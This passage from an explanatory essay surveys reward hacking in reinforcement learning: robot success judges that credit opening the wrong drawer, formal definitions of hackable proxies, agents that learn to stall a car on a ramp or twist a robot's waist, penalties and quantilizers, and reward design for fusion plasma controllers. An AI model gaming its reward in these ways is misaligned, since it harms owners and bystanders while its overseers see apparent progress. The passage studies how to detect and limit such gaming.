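| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward judge | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an average error of 0.906 grades on the same benchmark. More accurate judges led to better policies in the team's simulated experiments as well.

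All of these figures measure whether the robot completed the task. The top grade requires that "the final state satisfies all the requirements", and the grading scale has no term for force, speed or damage. A robot that jerks the drawer open and one that pulls it gently earn the same grade if the drawer ends up in the same place.

Sometimes a judge fails in a way that engineers would notice at once. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to assemble a nut, and the judge awarded success before the robot had finished. The judged reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

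*VLAW* (2026) reports that a judge was too optimistic about robot attempts when asked for a plain yes or no. Accepting an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the number of false successes. A stricter threshold can help when the judge gives "yes" a lower probability for failed attempts than for successful ones.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that a threshold would not remove. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a published judge that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt. The simulator separately recorded how far each drawer had moved.

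Before this training, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training with the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the range of chance.

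Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. In most failures, the robot barely moved anything and scored low. Training makes attempts with above-average scores more common, so the robot opened both the right and the wrong drawer more often. A second judge, from *RoboReward*, gave both successes and wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.95 and had the same effect.

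Engineers could easily miss this. Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, which looks reassuring, but the figure drops to 54% for wrong-drawer failures, little better than chance. The success rate also rises during training, so a team that tracks only that rate sees steady progress.

Luo and colleagues found a repair that uses the simulator's exact state. After each attempt, they copy the simulated scene, return every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and make new images for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no credit. They tested the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row:

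| Reward used in simulated training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The repair removes the credit for disturbing other objects but adds no penalty, so a robot that opened both drawers could still earn full reward. In the reactor example, putting unnamed objects back would return the nut to its place beside the valve before the judge saw the scene. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever another object moved, but this failed on the drawer task because successful attempts nudged the other drawers slightly.

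These drawer scores don't include force or damage, and speed can affect the reward in an unhelpful way. Robometer's published training recipe subtracts a penalty for every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, so it rewards finishing sooner. In one set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

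### What the judge cannot see

Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on videos from a collection of 1,117 real robot attempts. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones. Scores given during an attempt were less reliable because they followed how far the motion had progressed more closely than the state of the task. Some test videos lacked the camera view needed to decide whether the robot had succeeded. None of the judges flagged the missing view, so covering that camera would not reliably produce a warning.

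For *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a person labeled 200 videos from public robot datasets and found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. Chen's learned judge has no "ambiguous" option and gives only a probability for success and one for failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on new recordings of a familiar robot and 78.2% on robot attempts from laboratories outside its robot-specific training data. Chen did not test the judge as a reward for training.

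Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian and colleagues on a physical robot, in which learned judges gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour. Human evaluators could see that the behaviour was dangerous and rejected it.

The nut would give a video judge much less evidence. At 130 metres per second, it crosses a 10-metre view in less than a tenth of a second. Chen's judge receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera. In a one-minute attempt, these are nearly seven seconds apart, so the chance that any of them shows the nut in flight is about 1%.

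## How stronger optimisation changes the outcome

At the start of training, a robot does its job so badly that almost any change that raises its reward also helps its owner. Later it may learn to break open a vacuum chamber, which raises the reward further but endangers a passer-by. At some point between these stages, earning more reward stops being good for the owner.

This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in writing about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know more usually score higher, but a student under enough pressure may cheat, which raises the score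 without adding knowledge. The law doesn't specify how much pressure is too much or whether every measure eventually fails.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a goal hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Let Ĵ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the proxy, and J(π) its expected total under the designer's goal. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

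Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the reward counts.

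That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The second reward averages 1 for the attic-only robot and 0.9 for the other, but the owner gets an average of 1 clean room from the attic-only robot and 1.9 from the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. The only exception is the useless case where the proxy or the goal scores every policy the same.

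The simplest version of the proof lets the robot choose between two policies by tossing a weighted coin before the job. Suppose the proxy and the goal never disagree, so they share a best policy and a worst one. For any third policy, some weighting of the coin between best and worst gives the same average score under the proxy, and some weighting does so under the goal. If these weightings differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would score higher than the third policy on one measure and lower on the other. The weightings must therefore be equal for every policy, so the proxy and the goal rank all policies identically.

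The result still holds if the robot only uses policies close to the highest proxy reward. For a finite list of policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight combinations of rooms, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the goal.

Almost every real reward is therefore hackable, so an engineer learns little from knowing that a particular reward is. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because a robot could solve climate change instead, which would earn no reward but greatly please its owner. Training is very unlikely to produce such a robot. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related objection that hackability does not determine whether the policy a robot learns does good, harm or catastrophic harm.

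Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead compare the trained robot's policy with a reference policy, such as ordinary human practice. They count a reward as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Training on that proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy gets less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly applies the older definition to only two policies, the trained one and a reference.

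A reward can be hackable under the first definition without being hacked under the second. In the earlier budget example, a robot whose reward omitted bystander safety always finished at a true value of 14.14. That reward is hackable under the first definition for every owner. If it also correlates with the goal in ordinary practice, training hacks it under the second definition for an owner who started at 15, but not for one who started at 12.

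A high correlation between the reward and the designer's goal is weak protection, because it is measured only on what happens under the reference policy. If no technician has ever broken open a chamber, the reactor reward could match the owner's goal perfectly in every maintenance record and still be higher for breaking one open.

### Experiments with more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test of what happens as agents become more capable. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a highway, setting restrictions in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the video game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on them and scored the results with a separate true reward. Their main measure of capability was the size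 of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
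| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, a car had to merge from a ramp onto a highway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

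Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. In *Riverraid*, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. It had looked harmless as networks grew, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More virus testing, which gave the pandemic agent better information, lowered its true reward slightly.

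The researchers made the proxies flawed on purpose, so five failures in nine does not estimate how often real rewards fail. Some of the failures also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger pandemic networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it included a political penalty for acting before the public could see an outbreak. In the insulin task, the "true" reward was based on the patient's expected bill, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but increased the bill. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the roles in a diabetes simulator, making health the goal and using a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin.

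More capability can also be harmless. When the proxy reward in *Riverraid* was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and earned more points in the actual game.

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases they measured, both early in training and at the end. Only the ramp example had a negative correlation. A designer who looked for failures by checking this correlation would therefore have missed most of them.

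In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) reports smaller failures in a simulated humanoid robot. After Bora removed a penalty for twisting the waist, the robot walked with its waist turned to the 45-degree limit at every step. Its usual training figures were better than those of a corrected policy, with a reward of 27.4 compared with 25.7 and a fall rate of 2.8% compared with 5.3%. Because no part of the reward kept the waist straight, even a slight advantage from twisting could push it to the limit.

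The same robot crept forward when it was supposed to stand still. The reward for matching a commanded speed of zero was e^(−v²/0.25), where v is the robot's speed in metres per second. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot still earned 85% of the maximum, so a small gain in balance could outweigh the reward lost by drifting. Adding a penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. Bora used one robot design, one continuous line of training and no physical robot, and did not vary the agent's capability. The examples show that even a weak incentive can change behaviour, but they do not replicate Pan and colleagues' result.

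*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests watching for training steps where the proxy rises while an independent measure of the task falls. This check misses exploits the agent had from the start, and it works only if the independent measure can detect the failure. Bora's training program made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average error across joints and time stayed below 0.25 radians. The average was 0.06 to 0.07, so the exercise kept getting harder even though the hip meant to lift the leg missed its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees).

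### Why the goal can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point with geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face. If training starts inside the solid and the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward always rises until the policy reaches a face, but may fall as the policy moves along it.

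Suppose a maintenance robot divides ten hours among raising output, taking precautions and waiting. It receives 2 points of reward for each hour on output, 1 for each hour on precautions and 0 for each hour of waiting. The owner values those hours at 1, 2 and 0 points respectively.

| Stage | Output | Precautions | Waiting | Reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 | 10 |
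| No waiting left | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 16.67 | 13.33 |
| Highest reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Training first turns waiting time into output, because this raises reward fastest. Once no waiting time is left, the robot can gain more reward only by cutting precautions. By the end, the owner is exactly as well off as at the start. Karwowski and colleagues would still count this as a failure, because they measure the loss from the best point reached during training. If the even split were the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it as a failure, because the robot ends no worse than it started.

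Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small environments, goals and proxies to see how common such drops are. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The drops were milder in agents that gave little weight to future rewards, which fits the earlier results on limiting how far ahead an agent optimises. The environments were grids, trees and random networks of states with randomly generated rewards, so the percentage does not apply to robots.

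The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. The designer first chooses θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the rate for moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the example, the first stretch gains reward at the full rate and the second at half that rate. The actual angle is 60 degrees, and sin 60° is about 0.87, so the rule stops training when the waiting time runs out. A designer who knew the angle was less than 30 degrees could safely train to the end.

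The rule prevented every drop in the experiments. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as continuing would make the result worse by any goal within the chosen angle. If the designer chooses too small an angle, the rule may fail completely. This is a serious problem for the reactor, because the angle depends on the whole goal, including the safety of people outside the window. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that experts could estimate the angle by judging behaviour directly, but experts who overlook the nut would probably underestimate it.

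### Staying close to what people do

In the LessWrong exchange, Hobson's opponent wanted to use reinforcement learning to make only slight changes to a robot trained by imitation, just enough to stop it dropping or crushing things.

The best argument that less training is safer is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the robot tries. Suppose technicians break open a vacuum chamber in one job out of 100,000, and the robot begins by copying them. In 10,000 practice runs, it has only about a 10% chance of trying this, and if it doesn't, training can't reward it. Limiting the number of runs gives this protection even if nobody has thought of nuts or passers-by. But a million runs in a simulator would include the dangerous plan about ten times, and each time it would score well above average.

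The protection therefore depends on how far the reward can pull the robot away from its starting point. A common method subtracts a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one policy's choices differ from another's. If the designer multiplies the divergence by a number τ, the best policy chooses each plan with a probability proportional to

D(a) · e^(R(a)/τ),

where D(a) is how often people use plan a, and R(a) is its reward. Suppose the dangerous plan earns 9,400, as before, and every other plan earns 9,000. The robot's chance of choosing the dangerous plan then depends on τ:

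| τ | Chance of the dangerous plan |
|---|---|
| No reward, only imitation | 1 in 100,000 |
| 400 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 40 | 18% |
| 20 | 99.98% |

Cutting the penalty from 100 to 20 makes a rare accident nearly certain. A light adjustment is therefore safe only if someone has worked out how light it must be. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) studies adjustments of this form and includes an example in which they make acceptable outputs rarer, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability in training.

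Hobson objected that an imitating robot would be no cleverer than people, but this mattered little to his opponent, who wanted cheap labour. The opponent estimated that designing a bridge accounts for about 10% of its cost, and that most of the rest is physical work people already know how to do. Hobson doubted that such robots would save so much, because engineers spend much of their time on problems such as a part that has snapped off inside a machine. The two disagreed less about the safety of imitation than about how much useful work it could do.

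### A penalty for leaving ordinary practice

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much protection a different penalty gives. Let G be the trained policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, and Ĝ its gain in proxy reward. Divide each by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy, σ or σ̂. Then

G/σ ≥ (1/r) · [Ĝ/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

χ² measures how far the trained policy departs from the reference policy. It is the ratio of how often the trained policy takes each action in each state to how often the reference does, averaged over what the trained policy does, minus 1. The theorem applies only if the trained policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have risen.

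The reactor example illustrates what the formula requires if we treat each complete procedure as a single action. Suppose the technicians' results vary with a standard deviation of 100 megawatt-hours, and the owner would give up 100,000 megawatt-hours to prevent one injury. The dangerous plan gains 400 megawatt-hours but carries a 1% chance of an injury, equivalent to an average loss of 1,000 megawatt-hours for the owner. The reward and the goal are otherwise identical. Because the dangerous plan is rare, their correlation is about 0.9995.

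A robot that always used the plan would use it 100,000 times as often as technicians do, so χ² would be 99,999. The penalty σ̂√((1 − r²)χ²) would be about 1,000 megawatt-hours, more than the gain of 400. The robot would do better to stay with ordinary practice, even though its reward includes nothing about injuries.

But the designer has to know the correlation to four decimal places. If 1,000 maintenance records happen not to include the dangerous plan, their correlation is exactly 1 and the calculated penalty is zero. A cautious designer might assume a correlation of 0.9, which raises the penalty to about 13,800. This larger penalty would also stop the robot from switching to a harmless improvement that technicians use just as rarely, because the penalty depends on how unusual a plan is.

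Penalising unusual actions one at a time can fail because small differences add up. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a chamber might open after five steps, each of which technicians take one time in ten. None is strange on its own, but all five occur together only once in 100,000 jobs. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences between the new policy and the reference in how often they reach each state and take each action there.

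The tasks used to test both kinds of penalty included one in which a small simulated robot waters tomatoes. The robot earned extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The figures are true rewards, so higher is better. Both penalties use χ².

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
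| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Policies trained without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy on all four tasks. Those trained with the penalty on states and actions did better than the reference on all four, though in the pandemic task they gained only a small part of the possible improvement. The results with the penalty use the best strength for each task, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

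Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that an assumed correlation with the proxy allows. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. They say accurate estimates of how often each policy visits each state are crucial. The correlation also doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be in states the reference policy never visits, so their guarantee doesn't cover policies that visit those states.

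### Choosing among the best ordinary plans

A quantilizer puts a fixed limit on how much more likely any plan can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem is an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with the plans people ordinarily use, ranks them by reward, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random. If people use plan a with probability D(a), the quantilizer uses it with probability

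Q(a) = D(a)/q

if the plan lies within the best fraction, and never if it lies outside. A plan on the boundary gets a reduced share. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary practice. If technicians break open the chamber once in 100,000 jobs and q is 1%, the robot does so at most once in 1,000 jobs.

A smaller q gives more reward and more risk. Suppose the technicians' rewards follow a bell curve with an average of 9,000 and the same standard deviation of 100:

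| Fraction q | Average reward | Highest possible chance of the dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, pure imitation | 9,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 9,175 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 9,267 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,337 | 1 in 100 |

Each row after the first allows ten times the risk of the row above, but the extra reward shrinks from 175 to 92 and then to 70. This quantifies Hobson's objection. The quantilizer can consistently match the best human work, but it can't use a method that nobody has used.

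The limit holds only if the robot quantilizes over whole plans. If it instead quantilizes each step separately with q at 10%, a step that technicians take one time in ten can become certain. All five steps that open the chamber could then become certain, which would make the whole plan certain. The limit also applies to each job separately, so the risk accumulates over many jobs. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per job, a robot that does 1,000 jobs has a 63% chance of breaking open a chamber at least once, compared with about 1% for technicians doing the same number.

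*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to faulty reward readings. The agent explores at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those with a high observed reward. If few of those states have falsely high readings, it will probably choose one whose true reward is also high. A robot could explore this way in a simulator, but doing so in a power station could cause an accident.

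The quantilizer protects least against shortcuts that people already take. A technician who skips the cordon outside the window finishes sooner, so technicians probably skip it more often in the fastest jobs than in the average job. If they skip it in one job out of a hundred, and those jobs are the fastest, a quantilizer with q set to 1% will skip it every time.

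## Reward functions used on real fusion machines

The robot that breaks open a vacuum chamber is imaginary, but physicists already use reinforcement learning to run parts of real fusion experiments. The learned controllers hold and shape the plasma, the hot ionised gas in which fusion takes place, rather than repairing the machine. Their reward functions have between three and about ten terms, compared with the two checks in Hobson's.

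### What a plasma controller adjusts

Most of this work uses tokamaks, doughnut-shaped vacuum vessels surrounded by magnetic coils whose fields keep the plasma off the walls. The plasma can drift or deform within milliseconds, so a control system has to adjust the coil voltages thousands of times a second. If the system loses control, the plasma collapses and releases its energy into the vessel, which physicists call a disruption. Wang, So and colleagues (2024) write in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* that an unmitigated disruption in a planned power plant may stop the machine for months or longer.

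Controllers steer a few features of the plasma's cross-section. These include the boundary, which is the outermost closed magnetic surface, and the magnetic centre, which all the closed surfaces surround. They also include X-points, where the boundary crosses itself. From an X-point, field lines carry escaping heat to a part of the vessel built to withstand it. Physicists call a plasma with this shape "diverted" and one that touches the wall "limited".

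A typical learned controller reads magnetic sensors and coil currents and sets the voltage or current of each coil. Some controllers also set the fuel gas supply or the heating power.

### Turning errors into scores

Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes the controller that began this work, built for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. TCV can hold a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down, so the researchers trained the controller in a simulator. A single neural network set the voltages of all 19 coils, a job that previously took a separate controller for each coil. On the real machine, it produced several plasma shapes and held two plasmas in the vessel at once.

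The reward that Jonas Degrave and colleagues published in *Nature* had, for one elongated plasma, terms for the plasma's current, its shape and the currents in the coils. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) refined this design. Each term converts an error, such as the distance between the plasma's boundary and its target, to a score between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a "good" error that scores 1 and a "bad" error that scores 0.1.

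Some reward terms measure distance from a target, but Tracey and colleagues note that a term can also steer the policy away from plasma states that are undesirable or that the simulator models badly. Avoiding badly modeled states resembles the *IndustReal* correction for overlapping parts.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this reward for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. It has three terms, for the average error along the boundary, the error in the magnetic centre and the error in the X-point. Each error Δ, in centimetres, receives the score

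s(Δ) = 2 / (1 + 19^(Δ/8)).

A perfect match scores 1. An error of 1 cm scores 0.82, 2 cm scores 0.65, 4 cm scores 0.37 and 8 cm, the "bad" value, scores 0.10. If the plasma strays more than 16 cm from its target, the training attempt ends. Every step gives a positive reward, so when an attempt ends early, the policy loses the reward from the remaining steps.

A stricter scale can make a controller more precise, but it can also hinder its learning. Tracey and colleagues tested stricter scales in simulation. For the task of holding a plasma in its starting shape, they changed the bad value for the boundary from 5 cm to 2.5 cm and the good value from 0.5 cm to zero. The average boundary error fell from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. In a harder task, the controller had to form a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points, and bring them together. Controllers trained from the start with a strict scale for X-points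 had an average X-point error of 1.20 cm, compared with 0.67 cm for the ordinary scale. A policy that puts an X-point far from its target scores almost nothing on the strict scale, and small improvements hardly change its score, so training gets little information about which changes help. Controllers that learned with the ordinary scale and then continued with the strict one reached 0.29 cm.

### Combining the scores with a smooth minimum

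The training program needs a single reward, and the obvious way to get one is to average the scores. But an average lets the policy neglect one term if it does well enough on the others. Designers of plasma controllers therefore often use a smooth minimum, which is a weighted average that gives most weight to the lowest score:

R = Σ rᵢe^(βrᵢ) / Σ e^(βrᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the score for term i, and β is a negative number, which Subbotin and colleagues set to −5. The more negative β is, the closer the result is to the lowest score.

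Suppose one policy matches the boundary and the magnetic centre perfectly but leaves the X-point 8 cm from its target, while another policy is 2 cm off on all three:

| Policy | Boundary | Centre | X-point | Average | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-point neglected | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| All three slightly off | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Averaging the three terms gives a higher reward to the policy that neglects the X-point. With a smooth minimum, perfect scores on the other two terms can't make up for that neglect.

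The protection covers only the scores that enter the formula separately. On DIII-D, the boundary score is based on the plain average of the errors at points along the boundary. If nine of ten points are perfect and the tenth is 8 cm off, the average error is 0.8 cm and the boundary still scores 0.85. Tracey and colleagues also use a smooth function to combine the errors at individual boundary points, so the worst point largely determines the score.

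With β at −5, raising a score that is more than 0.2 above the combined reward lowers the reward slightly. If the X-point score is stuck at 0.10, a policy that lets the other two scores fall from 1 to 0.3 raises its reward from 0.12 to 0.18, because the formula then gives the worst score less weight. The highest possible reward still requires a perfect score on every term, so the effect matters only while training can't improve the worst score.

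Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative β removes the incentive to improve anything except the worst term, even when progress on other terms would help the policy discover how to improve the worst one.

A smooth minimum can't account for a goal that the designer left out of the reward. If the reactor robot's output is scored as a share of the 10,000 megawatt-hours possible in 100 hours, and radiation scores 1 when nothing leaks, the dangerous procedure gets a reward of 0.97 and the ordinary one gets 0.94. Adding a third score for the chance that nobody is hurt still leaves the dangerous procedure ahead, 0.97 to 0.95, because its 99% chance scores 0.99, which is not the lowest of its three scores. The designer would also have to choose a scale on which a 1% risk of injury counts as bad. If that risk scored 0.1, the dangerous procedure's reward would be only 0.12.

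### Getting the plasma off the wall

Some plasma controllers have stopped improving at a stage that already earned a fairly high reward, like the robot arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it. One TCV task required the controller to stretch a limited plasma, move it and then form an X-point. In simulation, the reward rose to about 80 out of 100 and stayed there for a long time, because the controller could hold a limited plasma but had not learned to divert it.

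Tracey and colleagues sped up this discovery by dividing the task into chunks. Some simulators started at a later stage, so the controller practised every stage from the beginning. It reached a reward of 96 in about 10 hours, compared with 40 hours without the chunks.

Tracey and colleagues also saw a risk in resetting the coil currents at the start of each chunk. A controller might learn to drive the currents hard at the end of one chunk because the next would be unaffected. Hobson's solvent posed the same kind of problem, since it caused trouble only during a later task. Some of the simulators therefore always ran the full task, so that high currents carried over from one stage to the next. The team saw no sign of the problem in simulation or on TCV.

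In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) used a bonus instead. They trained a controller in a simulation of EAST, a tokamak in China, to enlarge and divert a small limited plasma and raise its current, all within 1.2 seconds. Most of the reward terms are combined in a smooth minimum, which can't exceed 1. Once the plasma has been diverted for ten observations with a current above 100 kiloamperes (kA), the controller earns an extra point at every step.

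The bonus is outside the smooth minimum, so it can outweigh any loss of accuracy that doesn't end the attempt. In three example runs with final targets between 217 and 323 kA, the X-points formed after 0.20 to 0.21 seconds, at a current of about 100 kA. The controller also stretched the plasma much faster than its targets required, and nearly every version the team trained did the same.

Adishchev and colleagues intended the bonus to allow short deviations from the targets. They suggest that the unusual shape makes the change smoother and the plasma more stable. That may be right, but the controller may simply be diverting the plasma to earn the bonus, since it does so at almost exactly the lowest current that qualifies.

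### Scoring limits and enforcing them

Tokamak designers keep a controller within the machine's limits by lowering its reward near a limit, ending the training attempt, or restricting the commands that reach the coils.

The EAST reward includes a score for the coil closest to its maximum current. The score is 1 up to 95% of the maximum, then falls linearly to 0.05 at the maximum. While the plasma is still limited, the reward has nine terms. If a coil reaches its maximum and the other eight terms all score 1, the smooth minimum falls to about 0.11. The largest current in each of the three example runs was between 10.4 and 11.1 kA, below 95% of the 12.5 kA maximum. Below the 95% threshold, the term does not reward lower currents, even if they would strain the coils less.

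A training attempt ends if the plasma current strays more than 50 kA from its target, or if a point on the plasma's boundary strays more than 20 cm from its target. It also ends if the plasma becomes too small or its magnetic field too twisted for safe operation. Another rule ends the attempt if the currents spread too far apart in the coils of the central solenoid, a stack of coils in the hole of the doughnut that drives the plasma's current. The designers wanted the controller to shape the plasma with other coils, and this rule discourages it from using the solenoid instead.

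Wang and colleagues subtract penalties near the limits. Their policy shuts down a simulated plasma in SPARC, a tokamak that the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. It has to lower the plasma current from 8.7 to below 2 million amperes while keeping eight other quantities within limits that the operator chooses. Its reward at each step is

r = [1 if the current is at or below the goal] + guide + b₁ + … + b₈.

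The guide term rises as the current falls. Each b is a barrier term, which stays close to zero well inside a limit and drops steeply near it. The policy takes the limits as inputs, so an operator can change them without retraining the policy.

A barrier term discourages the policy from breaching a limit but doesn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues cap how negative each term can become, to prevent numerical problems during training, and add the terms together. A large enough reward elsewhere can therefore outweigh a breach, just as extra electricity can outweigh an injury penalty that is too small. In their tests, the policy mostly stayed within the limits but slightly exceeded one of them near the end of some shutdowns. It also had trouble staying within a strict limit on how fast the plasma's energy may change, even when they raised the penalty. They suspect that this limit was sometimes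 impossible for any policy to meet, and a heavier penalty would not change that.

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu, with one limit set outside the reward. No coil's voltage command may change by more than 20 volts per millisecond. If the policy outputs a larger change, the control program cuts it back to 20 volts, whatever the policy has learned.

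HL-3's power supplies also limit each coil's current to one zero crossing, so the reward function subtracts 1 point whenever the policy's simulator predicts a further crossing in a coil. The rest of the reward compares the plasma's current, position and shape with their targets and gives the most weight to the largest errors.

### Results in simulation and on the machines

| Work | Where it ran | Result |
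|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues | TCV | Produced several plasma shapes and held two plasmas at once |
| Tracey and colleagues | TCV | Average boundary error of 0.70 to 0.86 cm in a holding task, down from 1.21 cm; snowflake plasma disrupted |
| Subbotin and colleagues | DIII-D | Later controllers kept the boundary within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm |
| Wu and colleagues | HL-3 | Controlled the plasma for up to 0.4 seconds; early runs often disrupted afterwards |
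| Adishchev and colleagues | Simulation of EAST | Diverted the plasma in 86% of 1,024 scenarios and kept it diverted to the end in 58% |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulation of SPARC | Shut the plasma down, with small breaches of limits |

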